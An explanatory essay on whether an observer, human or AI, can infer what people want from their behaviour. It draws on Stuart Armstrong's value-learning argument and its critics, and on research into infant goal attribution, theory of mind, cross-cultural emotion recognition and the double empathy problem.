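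### An alien who trusts the wrong kind of speech

Armstrong illustrates the fourth step with a story about an alien who studies humans. He wrote it after Rohin Shah questioned whether a very intelligent observer could be unable to learn another species' theory of mind. The alien notices that people say different things depending on whether they are in public or in private, and whether they are emotional or calm. Members of her own species are, roughly speaking, sincere when they speak in public under strong emotion, so she concludes that humans are too.

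She finds plenty of evidence for her view that public, emotional speech is more reliable than private, calm speech. When some people calmly write that strong emotion is authentic, she takes this as a moment of honesty in an otherwise unreliable state. People praise the powerful in public and go out of their way to serve them, but mock them in private. Because their actions match their praise, she treats the mockery as a bonding ritual. Both kinds of speech are full of contradictions, but her theories better explain those in public, emotional speech.

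Someone who wanted to correct her would probably take her aside and explain the mistake calmly, and she would discount the explanation because it was calm and private. She might also agree politely, since she thinks calm agreement is a social convention that commits her to nothing. Her human friends might take a long time to realise they had not convinced her.

Once they did, they could try telling her in public and with strong emotion. But other people would be saying the opposite just as loudly, and her friends' speeches would sound odd because they had planned them calmly in private. She might then refine her theory to say that emotional speeches are insincere when they express conclusions people reached in private. This would make her mistake harder to fix, even though Armstrong points out that the refinement is roughly true, since the staged speeches are about as sincere as the private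 remarks behind them.

Armstrong allows that an observer might be able to correct such a mistake. He separates a strong hypothesis, that even an observer with unlimited time could not learn an alien theory of mind, from a weaker one, that a clever observer with a lot of data could not learn it in a reasonable time. A few key assumptions and a great deal of observation might be enough, but his story suggests that the observer may need stronger assumptions than people expect.

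One reader rejected the premise that calm, private speech is closer to what people really want. He said that some people use excitement to express things they would otherwise hold back, and that he understood himself this way. His objection shows that people disagree about an assumption Armstrong treated as a basic fact. Another reader proposed that the alien find facts people have a motive to lie about and check whether their public or private statements are more often true. This test would tell her when people are honest about facts. To apply the result to wants, she would have to assume that people are honest about their wants in the same settings. That assumption is fairly modest, but she could not confirm it by checking the facts.

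### Agreement and accuracy

Armstrong's formula compares three people's judgements with each other, and has no term for what the smoker really wants. In *Dehumanisation errors* (2020), he considers the objection that if wants are only interpretations, nobody can be wrong about them. He replies that people share a rough theory of mind, and he defines an error as a departure from it. This definition makes it almost automatically true that people are good at reading each other. The fourth step then amounts to a prediction that a different mind would disagree with people about what they want. Such disagreement would still be a serious problem for anyone who had to rely on that mind for help.

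The definition fits less well if values include what a person would endorse on reflection. The smoker and both his colleagues might agree today that he enjoys smoking too much to want to stop, but he might change his mind after thinking about it for a month. The three judgements in the formula would match even though they were wrong about what he would endorse on reflection.

In a discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice* (2018), a critic said they would reject any AI that acted on people's current judgements of someone's values, because those judgements could rest on bad information or confused philosophy. Armstrong asked what it would mean for the person to "actually" have different values. The critic offered only a rough definition: whatever an observer would conclude with a lot of time and information. Armstrong shared the worry that relying on present judgements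 could prevent moral improvement, so his own proposal would also count what people want to want, such as a smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes.

### Innate, learned or written down

The third step is that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The theorems support only the narrower claim that nobody can deduce these assumptions from behaviour. When a child hears her father say "Grandma wants to go home", she gets an interpretation of her grandmother's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Thousands of such remarks could give all the children in a town the same assumptions, even if none were innate.

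But her father's remark is also behaviour. Armstrong (2020) notes in *Learning human preferences* that the impossibility result applies even to an observer who knows everything every human would do or write in every situation. To learn from the remark, the child has to treat it as a true description of her grandmother, not just a sound her father makes on such occasions. So she must start with something, but it could be as general as a tendency to believe what adults tell her. Only evidence about infants can show whether children start with more than that.

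*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats rationality itself as a script that people learn from their society. It proposes that the brain completes patterns based on memories, identity and the social situation, and that this process produces a person's preferences. If so, the smoker's colleagues might agree about him because they grew up with the same stories about quitting and relapsing. The paper argues that its theory is preferable to theories based on rewards because it explains the same behaviour with fewer basic assumptions. But a simpler theory could still be wrong about how children come to share a view of other people.

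Programmers can also write the assumptions down. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports recovering the values behind people's choices in studies of social preferences, which measure how people weigh their own gains against other people's. It uses a statistical model that specifies how values lead to choices. The researchers supplied that link, so the program needs no empathy module. The method works only to the extent that their model is right, and the paper calls its work the simplest version of the idea.

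Engineers often build these shared assumptions into their systems without noticing. Armstrong's example is a team making a clickbait detector. The programmers train a neural network on headlines and adjust it until the results look reasonable, but they choose the headlines and judge the results by their own sense of which articles people would click on without really wanting to read. Armstrong does not object to this, since other people would mostly make the same judgements. But he expects the detector to do badly on unfamiliar material, because the programmers' judgement is reliable only in typical situations.

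The necessary assumptions may also be much simpler than the values they help to identify. Armstrong describes a short program that inspects an artificial agent's code for one component that scores histories of events and another that uses those scores to choose actions. If the program can confirm that the agent makes its choices this way, it reports the first component as the agent's values. Otherwise it reports that the agent has none. The scoring component could be millions of lines long without making the inspecting program any longer.

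This program would find nothing in a human brain, because brains are not divided into neatly separated components. Armstrong hopes for a more complicated version that would only have to work on humans. That version would need more than a complete map of the brain. In a sequel also called *Learning human preferences*, he compares such a map to a diagram without labels, on which an observer could mark almost any part as "preferences". The observer would have to add assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that red faces and shouting are signs of anger.

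Armstrong has also suggested, in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, that it might be enough to tell an AI that already understood human concepts to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. When a reader asked whether he could find the right assumptions that way himself, he said he could not, but that the method would come closer than other approaches and might be refined until it worked.

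### Doorknobs and flooping

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks that a mind very different from a human one could learn what wanting is from examples. In a discussion of *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, he compared this to learning the word "doorknob". Someone who hears the word in ten situations looks for what they have in common and attaches the word to that concept. There will be borderline cases, but nobody needs a special mental module for doorknobs, and Byrnes thinks the same is true of wanting. One of his ten examples of wanting would be that a person in a normal state of mind who says he wants to do something is probably motivated to do it.

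He would give an alien these ten examples, together with videos and a lot of other unlabelled information about humans. He expects her to form a concept that matches the human one except in borderline cases. Her way of modelling the world would have to be at least vaguely similar to a human's, which he finds plausible because she lives in the same universe, but her motives and biases could be completely different. He also gives the example of a prison guard who no longer sees the prisoners as human beings and feels nothing for them, but can still tell that one is trying to escape.

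Armstrong disagreed. He said that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas motives are interpretations that observers put on agents, even if those observers know every physical fact about the universe.

Byrnes answered with a story about a new factory worker who follows a colleague on her first day. The colleague walks up to a large machine, says it is "flooping" again, hits it, and says that probably fixed it. This happens several times a day, and the new worker gradually learns that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise and has a loose belt and a gear out of place. Sometimes neither she nor her colleague can tell whether the machine is flooping. An alien could learn "wants to take a walk" from labelled examples in the same way, then "wants to braid her hair" and "wants to be accepted", and after enough of these, the general concept of wanting.

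The story is a partial answer to Armstrong's objection. The new worker can learn to use "flooping" as her colleague does, even if the word reflects only how her colleague thinks about the machine. An alien could likewise learn to apply "wants" as people do without first settling whether wants exist independently of observers. But what the alien learned would depend on who supplied the labels. If an economist labelled every lapse as something the smoker wanted, the alien would see the same behaviour but learn a different concept.

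Byrnes did not think his proposal contradicted the theorem. In Armstrong's terms, the labels are normative assumptions, so both accept that the alien needs information beyond the behaviour. They disagree about how much. Byrnes noted that with an astronomical number of examples, a learner could look up each answer. With fewer examples, it has to generalise, and it may not generalise as people do.

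### How far a few examples would go

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong set out an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic case, a program receives a few labelled examples, such as one case of anchoring marked as a bias, and forms roughly the same categories of preference, belief and bias that people have. Those few labels then let it learn from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, because it can tell which statements to take literally and which are lies or exaggerations.

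In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled to separate with a few examples. Armstrong thinks that anchoring is formally very close to a taste and has little in common with other biases, such as racial bias or hindsight bias. The moral preference for purity uses some of the same mechanisms as disgust. A program might correctly sort the examples it had seen and then make large mistakes on new ones. Its programmers could correct these mistakes, but it would go wrong again as soon as it reached cases they had not labelled.

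Reading more would not necessarily help such a program. Armstrong quotes a line attributed to Herodotus that ranks civil strife as far worse than a united war effort, and war as worse than peace. A sensible reader would ask whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through, and how war has changed since. To answer, she would rely on what she already knows about people's preferences and biases, which is what the program is meant to learn. Greater intelligence would not solve this either, just as an ideal reasoner would still misclassify ambiguous pictures if it had too few labelled examples of them.

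Sammy Martin, who commented on the essay, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. The smoker might accept a cigarette but approve of a colleague who refused to give him one. If his values are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. Martin expected this comparison to reduce, but not eliminate, the labels a program needs, and thought that experiments could show by how much. The method assumes that biases differ more between action and approval than values do.

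Armstrong has also proposed that a program should learn how people judge each other's wants, since it could then apply the same method to anyone. His critic in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants* replied that this method is just as hard to identify from observation as the wants themselves. Armstrong agreed that it was no easier but did not think it was impossible.

A reader of the sequel gave a reason to expect the optimistic case. When hockey teams change ends at the start of the second period, an observer who keeps a separate record of what each team wants only has to note that the goals have been swapped. Without that separation, she would have to describe the new pattern of play from scratch. It might therefore be useful for a non-human program that predicts behaviour to represent wants separately, as people do. Armstrong replied that this separation is easy for people because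 they have a theory of mind, but might not be easy for a program without one. He thought the question needed empirical research.

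## Whether the shared assumptions are innate or learned

Psychologists have studied which assumptions people use to judge what others want, and how early in life they start using them. Their findings bear on the argument that people share built-in assumptions about each other. If infants are born with these assumptions, a differently built mind would have to get them some other way, but if children learn them from what adults say, a machine might learn them from the same speech.

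### Weighing rewards against costs

*The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes that from early infancy people expect others to maximise utility, the reward they get minus the cost of getting it. An observer can use this expectation to predict someone's actions from her preferences. He can also infer her probable preferences from her actions, which researchers call inverse planning. In the Bayesian version, he gives each possible preference a starting probability, then raises the probability of those that would have made her action likely.

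Suppose an office worker goes to get a snack. Fetching crisps from a nearby shelf takes one unit of effort, and fetching nuts from the kitchen takes three. A colleague knows that crisps are worth 5 units to her, so their utility is 4 after subtracting the effort. He thinks nuts are equally likely to be worth 3, 5 or 7 to her. He also assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so she usually picks the better option. She walks past the crisps and fetches the nuts.

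| Worth of nuts | Utility of nuts | Chance she fetches them | His starting probability | After she fetches nuts | If she had taken crisps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2% | 33% | 3% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 12% | 33% | 19% | 37% |
| 7 | 4 | 50% | 33% | 78% | 21% |

He gets the fifth column by multiplying each starting probability by the chance in the third column and rescaling the results to add up to one. His probability that she likes nuts better than crisps rises from 33 to 78 percent. If both snacks had been one unit away, the same choice would have raised it only to 59 percent, so her extra effort is evidence too. He would have learned less if she had taken the crisps, because someone who prefers nuts may still not think they are worth the walk.

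These conclusions depend on the normative assumption that people tend to choose what is better for them. An observer who assumed the opposite would conclude from the same walk that nuts are most likely worth only 3, with a probability of 42 percent.

It also needs a rule for telling costs from rewards, since the woman might not care about nuts and just enjoy the walk. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues think that people treat actions as costs and outcomes as rewards unless that fails to explain what they see. People also expect others to share many of their likes and dislikes, such as liking sweets and disliking wasted time, but they allow for individual differences.

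Young children already reason this way. In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose between crackers and cookies. He took the crackers when both were equally close and the cookies when the cookies were closer. The children said he preferred crackers, although he had chosen each once. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and a second liked both equally. Both took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. When the researchers asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one who preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

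Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe what people expect of each other and accept that real people often fail to maximise utility. They also leave habits aside, which might exclude the smoker's cigarette at eleven on Monday. If an observer counted that cigarette as a choice, the calculus would lead them to misinterpret the smoker's regular lapses, just as the Boltzmann model does. People must therefore use further assumptions to recognise a lapse.

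Adults also assume that people sometimes act because others expect them to. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) tested this with 200 Americans, who read about a diner deciding whether to return her tray. They thought that a norm of returning trays would make her more likely to return it even if she didn't want to. If she left the tray, they doubted that the norm existed, but they regained some confidence if an onlooker asked her to return it. An observer with no idea of norms might conclude that diners return trays because they enjoy it. Children have to learn at least the content of such norms, because the norms differ from place to place.

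### What infants expect

Infants cannot answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at things. In a typical experiment, an infant watches an event repeatedly until she starts to lose interest, and then sees two new versions of it. If infants look longer at one version, researchers infer that it surprised them.

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed 12-month-old infants a ball jumping over an obstacle to reach another ball. The researchers then removed the obstacle, and the ball either made the same jump again or went straight to its goal. Infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and the straight path was new. In a control version, the obstacle stood behind the ball from the start, so the jump was never necessary, and the difference in looking time disappeared. In *Teleological and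 referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003), Csibra reports the same pattern at nine months as well as twelve.

Twelve-month-olds can also work out a goal that they never see achieved. In another of Csibra's experiments, a large ball followed a small one, which went through a gap too narrow for the large ball. The large ball went around the barriers and continued the chase off the screen. When the researchers widened the gap, infants looked longer if the large ball still took the detour than if it went straight through.

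Infants might have learned only that things usually move in straight lines, so *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) compared two curved paths. Twenty infants aged six months watched a ball with a face jump over barriers of various heights, always just clearing them. A much lower barrier then appeared. The infants looked at an unnecessarily high jump for about 16 seconds on average and at a low jump for about 11. In a later experiment, infants first saw the ball jump high for no reason but still expected it to take the lower jump, so they could not have learned this expectation from the ball's earlier behaviour.

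Those studies concern how someone pursues a goal. Liu, Ullman et al. (2017) tested whether infants can also tell how much someone values the goal, as the colleague did with the nuts, in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*. An animated character jumped a low barrier to reach one friend but refused to jump a medium barrier. It jumped the medium barrier to reach another friend but refused to jump a high one. It had approached and refused each friend equally often, so only the effort differed. The character then stood between the two friends, with no barriers, and went to one of them.

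The 24 infants in this experiment looked longer when the character chose the friend for whom it had made less effort. Two more experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and with trenches, to check that infants were not just responding to height or distance. Across all 80 infants, the average looking time was 27.0 seconds when the character chose the friend it had seemed to value less and 21.6 seconds when it chose the other. A computer model that used inverse planning could account for these results and several earlier ones, while simpler models that used only effort or only rewards could not.

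### Whether infants learn this from their own actions

Infants can learn a good deal in ten months. Liu and colleagues say their experiments do not show where the ability comes from, and that infants might have acquired it by watching people or moving their own limbs. One theory holds that infants first discover goals through their own actions. Three-month-olds cannot yet pick things up, but after a few minutes of batting at toys while wearing Velcro "sticky mittens", they begin to treat other people's reaches as directed at objects.

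Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, tested 152 three-month-olds without this training. When an actor picked up a ball, infants showed only weak and inconsistent signs of expecting her to reach for it efficiently. The result was clearer when the ball lit up as she touched it. Infants who had seen her reach over a barrier looked longer at the same curved reach once the barrier was gone (about 15 seconds, compared with 12 for a direct reach). Infants who had seen curved reaches with no barrier looked slightly longer at the direct one. The effect disappeared when the ball lit up half a second late, before her hand had touched it.

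Liu and colleagues suggest that three-month-olds already see people as causing changes by contact, and that the mittens only make it easier for them to see how picking something up works. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring infant action processing*, note that the training may help because it gives infants information, not because they move. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches in the absence*, adds that infants understand the goals of actions they have never performed, such as jumping a barrier. A theory that infants understand other people's goals through their own actions would also have to explain how they came to understand their own goals.

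This evidence counts against the theory that infants must act before they can understand action. It doesn't show that the expectation is innate, because a three-month-old has spent weeks watching people's hands and may have learned it that way.

The effects in these studies are also fairly small. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants, covering expectations about objects as well as agents. Infants looked at unexpected events about two seconds longer than at expected ones, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. One test suggested that journals had favoured positive results, but another found no sign of this. The study helps answer the objection that infants are only reacting to visual changes, because different factors predicted their responses to surprising events and to visually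 new ones. Most of the infants probably came from white families in North America and Western Europe, which limits how far the results apply to people in general.

Some well-known findings about infants have not replicated. As further support for their theory, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues cited studies in which infants preferred characters who help others. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a replication across many laboratories, found evidence against that preference in the standard test, in which one character helps another up a hill. This result doesn't directly undermine the efficiency findings, but it is a reason not to rely on any single infant study.

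Csibra gives a more modest account of what infants understand. An infant can connect a ball's jump to its end point and check whether it was the easiest way there without thinking of the ball as wanting anything. He suggests that infants under a year old do only this, and that during their second year they combine this ability with others to understand mental states. If he is right, the infant studies show an early form of the assumption that people act efficiently, but not yet a concept of wanting.

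### Reading minds as a skill that people teach

In *The cultural evolution of mind reading* (2014), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith compare reading minds to reading print. People read print using specialised areas of the brain, and inherited disorders can make it harder. Yet literacy is not innate, because writing is too recent an invention for humans to have evolved brain areas for reading it. So the discovery of brain areas that specialise in understanding other people does not show that this understanding is innate either.

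Heyes and Frith accept that infants have mechanisms that give them accurate expectations about behaviour. They think deliberate reasoning about what someone believes or feels is a separate skill that adults teach children through conversation. On their account, a parent who says "she's crying because she thought you'd left" is teaching the child to reason about minds, roughly as parents teach the alphabet.

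Deaf people who learned language late grew up among other people but missed much of this conversation, so they provide a test. Researchers often use a false-belief task, in which someone puts a toy in a box and leaves, another person moves the toy, and the child has to say where the first person will look. Hearing children usually pass at about four or five. Deaf children whose parents sign fluently do about as well, but deaf children of hearing parents, who often learn to sign only at school, pass years later.

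Nicaraguan Sign Language arose among deaf schoolchildren in the late 1970s, and its first users had few signs for thinking and knowing. In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared adults who had learned this early form with younger signers who had learned a richer one. They tested both groups' understanding of false beliefs with a picture task that required little language. The adults mostly failed, and the younger signers did better. Over the next two years, some of the adults learned more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs improved.

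These signers were already in their twenties, so slow biological development is unlikely to explain their failures, even though some innate traits, such as adult teeth, appear late. The groups were small and the study was not a controlled experiment, but the adults' later improvement makes it more likely that language was the cause.

Conversation seems to matter less for recognising simple wants than for understanding false beliefs. In *Steps in theory-of-mind development for children with deafness or autism* (2005), Candida Peterson, Henry Wellman and David Liu gave deaf children a series of tasks, the easiest of which was to see that another person might want a snack the child disliked. Deaf children who had learned to sign late passed the tasks in the same order as hearing children, starting with this one, but were slower to reach the later ones, which included understanding false beliefs.

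The evidence supports different answers for different assumptions. Infants seem to expect others to act efficiently from very early on, whether or not they are born expecting this. The infant studies do not show that infants assume regret suggests a lapse, or that calm remarks about smoking are more reliable than remarks made during a craving. People could hardly apply such assumptions before they understood speech, and they may well learn them from the conversations that Heyes and Frith describe. A mind built differently from ours could learn from those conversations too, provided it started with some way of connecting what people say to what they want.

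### Machines with and without built-in assumptions

Researchers can also build a program without any of these assumptions and see what it learns. Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues did this in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). They trained a neural network to predict what simulated agents would do next as they moved around a small grid towards coloured objects. They did not build in the assumption that agents have goals or plan their routes. After training on many agents, the network could predict which object a new agent would go for from a little of its behaviour. It even predicted that an agent would head for an object's old position if the object had moved while the agent couldn't see it.

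The network learned all this from behaviour, but it was learning to predict behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule that out. To get it to state what an agent believed, the researchers trained it on cases in which agents reported their beliefs. These reports served as labels, and someone had to decide that they were true.

In 2021, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues introduced the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark*, a set of short animations modelled on infant experiments, to compare machines with infants. A program passes if it rates the unexpected ending as more surprising than the expected one. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Gala Stojnić and colleagues showed the animations to 11-month-olds and to neural networks. The infants expected an agent to keep going for the same object rather than return to the same place, and to take an efficient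 route. The networks did not reproduce these expectations, despite having trained on many similar animations.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, had already described a program with built-in inverse planning. The program assumed that agents have goals and pursue them more or less efficiently, and it was almost always right on most of the tasks. Matteo Bortoletto, Lei Shi and Andreas Bulling then improved on earlier neural networks in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (2024). Their network had no built-in planner, although they designed it to represent a scene as objects and the relations between them. It did better than previous systems on three of the five types of task.

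Building in the assumption that infants seem to make is an efficient way to reproduce their expectations, but the later network suggests that a program can learn some of those expectations without having it built in. These tests score only a program's predictions, so they don't show whether it has the right account of what an agent wants.

### Inferring some wants from others

Even an observer with the right assumptions will see only a small part of what someone cares about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that he does not want a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had a reason to show it. Programs can sometimes fill such gaps with statistics, as Spotify does when it recommends a band that a listener has never heard. He thinks this method will fail for highly personal situations and for events without precedent, such as a new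 kind of catastrophe.

His solution is that people want many things because those things serve other wants. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because it would threaten the cousin's health. An observer can therefore infer one want from another, just as she infers a want from an action. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, she probably wants to be vaccinated, and if she wants that, she probably wants to avoid flu.

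In De Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome to a person is its worth in itself plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at minus 100 and not having it at zero. She thinks her risk is 20 percent without the vaccine and 5 percent with it. Her expected loss falls from 20 to 5, so being vaccinated is worth 15 to her. If she also rates the vaccination itself at minus 5 because she dislikes it, the total is 10. If she believed she was immune, she would expect the vaccine to make no difference to her risk, and the total would be minus 5.

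Standard inverse reinforcement learning can miss this structure. When Miriam chooses the vaccine, a program may record vaccination as rewarding in itself and then have no way to infer that she wants to avoid flu. It might keep offering her vaccinations after she is immune.

De Font-Reaulx's method reduces how much an observer has to see, but it still requires normative assumptions. The observer must know some of Miriam's basic wants and what she believes, and must assume that her other wants serve the basic ones. The same reasoning can lead to conflicting conclusions when someone's wants conflict. An observer would infer from the smoker's wish to stay healthy that he wants to quit, but from his enjoyment of nicotine that he wants another cigarette.

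False beliefs cause a further difficulty. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it barely affects his health. Given that belief, the formula correctly implies that he wants to smoke. If the observer enters the true risk instead, the result is what he would want if he knew the facts, which is closer to what he would endorse on reflection. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of the two an AI should act on.

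## Where people misread one another

If people understand each other because their minds are alike, they should make more mistakes about people who are less like them. Psychologists have tested this prediction across cultures, between autistic and non-autistic people, and between groups that distrust each other. But a drop in accuracy would not by itself show that understanding someone takes a similar mind. Two people who grew up in the same town may think alike, but they have also spent years watching and listening to people like each other. Either the similarity or the experience could explain why they understand each other.

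Researchers also need a standard for deciding whether one person has misread another. They can't directly observe what a person wants, so most studies use something easier to check, such as the emotion an actor meant to show, the event a person was reacting to, or that person's own report.

### Explaining behaviour in different cultures

In the 1984 study that Armstrong cited, Joan Miller asked Americans and Hindus in India to explain other people's behaviour, and counted how often they referred to the person's character or attitudes and to the situation. If a participant said that a driver was careless, that he was selfish and that the road was wet, two thirds of the participant's explanations were about the person. Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, a textbook chart of Miller's data, shows that this proportion was higher for Americans than for Hindus, and that the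 gap was larger among adults than among children, as we would expect if people learn these habits of explanation as they grow up.

A comparison of American and Chinese students in *Culture and Cause* supports the same conclusion. The two groups saw different causes behind social events but not behind physical ones, so they did not simply differ in how they thought about causes in general. In reports of the same crimes, English-language newspapers put more weight on the criminal's character, while Chinese-language newspapers put more on the circumstances. *Culture and Cause* attributes the difference to implicit theories of behaviour, which people acquire through observation and upbringing.

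Both studies show that people can bring different assumptions to the same act, even though they all have human minds. An American and an Indian colleague, for example, might disagree about whether the smoker lapsed because he is weak-willed or because someone offered him a cigarette. Neither study could check which explanations were correct, so they do not show that anyone misread anyone.

### Recognising emotions across cultures

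Studies of emotion come closer to measuring accuracy. Typically, volunteers look at a photograph of someone posing an emotion and choose its name from a list. Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined many such studies in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002). They found that people recognise emotions from other cultures at better than chance, but do better with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group, a difference called the in-group advantage.

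*Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples*, from the online notes to psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, describes a review of 87 articles with more than 22,000 participants. People agreed on the expected emotion just under 80 percent of the time for faces from their own culture and 68 percent of the time for others. Guessing among six emotions would give 17 percent, so most of the ability carried over from one culture to another. Results for voices are similar. Laukka and Elfenbein's *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* combined 37 studies with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. It found that listeners recognized emotions across cultures at rates above chance, but did better with speakers from their own group.

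Two details of the 2002 review suggest that the advantage comes from experience. It was smaller between groups that had more contact, which Elfenbein and Ambady measured by whether the groups lived in the same country, how near they were and how much they telephoned each other. Majority groups were also worse at judging minorities than minorities were at judging them. People in a minority usually see far more of the majority than the majority sees of them, which could explain this difference. Similarity cannot explain it, because two groups are equally different from each other. *Cultural in-group advantage* tested 174 African American and European American students and 60 African and European students from abroad, using American faces and voices. The advantage sometimes followed culture and less often race, which also fits experience better than inherited differences.

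The advantage may be smaller than the review suggests. Matsumoto (2002), in *Methodological Requirements to Test a Possible In-Group Advantage*, objected that most of the studies could not properly detect it. In 66 of the 97, people from several cultures judged a single set of faces. If Americans beat Japanese volunteers at reading American faces, they may understand Americans better, or they may just be better at this sort of test. To tell which, researchers also need both groups to judge Japanese faces, and only 21 of the studies had such a balanced design.

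Matsumoto's own balanced studies found no in-group advantage. In one, 41 Americans and 44 Japanese judged 56 photographs of Japanese and white people. Americans were more accurate for every emotion except happiness, whichever group the face belonged to. But Matsumoto required the faces from both groups to show exactly the same muscle movements. One explanation of the in-group advantage is that cultures have "emotion dialects", small differences in how people show what they feel. Using identical expressions removes these differences, so the studies could not have found an advantage that came from knowing the local dialect.

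Cong, Yurdum and colleagues avoided both problems in *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* (2025). They filmed Dutch and Chinese people describing emotional events from their own lives, and then posing the same emotions. Each of 762 Dutch and 738 Chinese volunteers watched 64 silent clips and chose among eight emotions. The Dutch did better than the Chinese with clips from both countries, and both groups found the Chinese expressions easier to recognise. Cong and colleagues had expected each group to do better with its own members.

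With posed expressions, Dutch viewers outscored Chinese viewers by about 5 percentage points on Dutch faces and 2 on Chinese ones. The gap between those leads is the only sign of an in-group advantage. Averaged over the two groups, viewers did less than two points better with faces from their own culture, whereas the 2002 review put the average advantage at 9 percent. The researchers had also discarded clips that people from the same culture could not recognise at above-chance rates, which should, if anything, have favoured the in-group.

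All these volunteers live in countries that have a lot of contact with each other. *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (Gendron, Roberson and colleagues, 2014) compared 54 Himba adults, semi-nomadic herders from remote villages in north-western Namibia, with 68 Americans. Participants were given 36 photographs, in which six people each posed anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half of each group sorted the photographs freely into piles, so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion. The other half heard the six emotion words in their own language before sorting.

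The Americans who sorted freely produced roughly the six expected piles, but the Himba did not. When asked to name their piles, the Americans used an average of 4.5 words for specific emotions and the Himba 0.8. Hearing emotion words before sorting brought both groups closer to the expected pattern, although large differences remained. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies of another small-scale society, in Tanzania, that also found little evidence of universal emotion perception. It suggests that people interpret faces using knowledge learned from their culture.

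The people in the Himba study's photographs were posing, so a "correct" pile was one that matched the pattern psychologists expected, not what anybody felt. The study therefore does not show how badly the Himba would misread an American in daily life. The faces were also all American, so the design was not balanced in Matsumoto's sense. But if the human brain came with a fixed way to read facial expressions, Himba adults should have been able to sort the photographs as expected without hearing any words.

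### Autistic and non-autistic people

Autistic and non-autistic people may differ more deeply than the members of two cultures, since autism affects perception, movement and thought from early childhood. Psychologists have often described autistic people as having an impaired theory of mind. In 2012, the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that each group misunderstands the other, and called this the double empathy problem. *The social self* quotes him as saying that mutual understanding can break down between any two people, but is more likely to when their dispositions are very different. *Overcoming the Double Empathy Problem Within Pairs of Autistic and Non-autistic Adults* adds that people tend to blame the autistic person for these breakdowns, because non-autistic people rarely have them with each other or can easily repair them.

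Milton relied mostly on his own experience, anecdotes and a few interviews, so researchers set out to test his claim. In 2016, Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to one of four things an experimenter did on meeting them. Non-autistic observers saw only the reactions and had to choose which of the four had happened. They were right more often about the non-autistic people. Other observers rated the two groups as equally expressive for three of the four events, so lower expressiveness probably doesn't explain the difference.

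Observers also tend to like people less when they cannot read them. In *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably* (Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell, 2019), new observers watched the same videos and rated the autistic people less favourably than the non-autistic people. In both groups, people whom earlier observers had found easier to read received higher ratings, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.63. Readability could therefore account for between a third and two fifths of the variation in the ratings, although the correlations do not show that one causes the other.

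If similarity explains these results, autistic observers should be better than non-autistic ones at reading autistic people. In *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, a survey by Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson (2023), autistic and non-autistic people both said that they read their own group better. But people can misjudge how well they read others. *Do you feel me?* describes an experiment with photographs in which autistic observers were just as poor as non-autistic ones at recognising autistic people's emotional expressions. Experiments on movement support the prediction better, because both autistic and non-autistic observers predicted the actions of their own group more accurately.

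The best-known evidence for the double empathy problem came from a version of the game of telephone, in which an experimenter tells one person a story and it is passed along a chain. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 2020 study of this kind by Crompton and others. The original study had 72 participants, in chains that were all autistic, all non-autistic, or alternating between the two. Autistic and non-autistic chains preserved the story about equally well, but mixed chains did worse. In a regression, being in a mixed chain lowered a person's score by about six points, while the other two types of chain differed by only 0.13 of a point.

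For the new study, the researchers planned 54 chains of six people, and 311 people took part in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual one. About two thirds of the participants knew whether the others in their chain were autistic. The researchers registered their predictions before collecting data.

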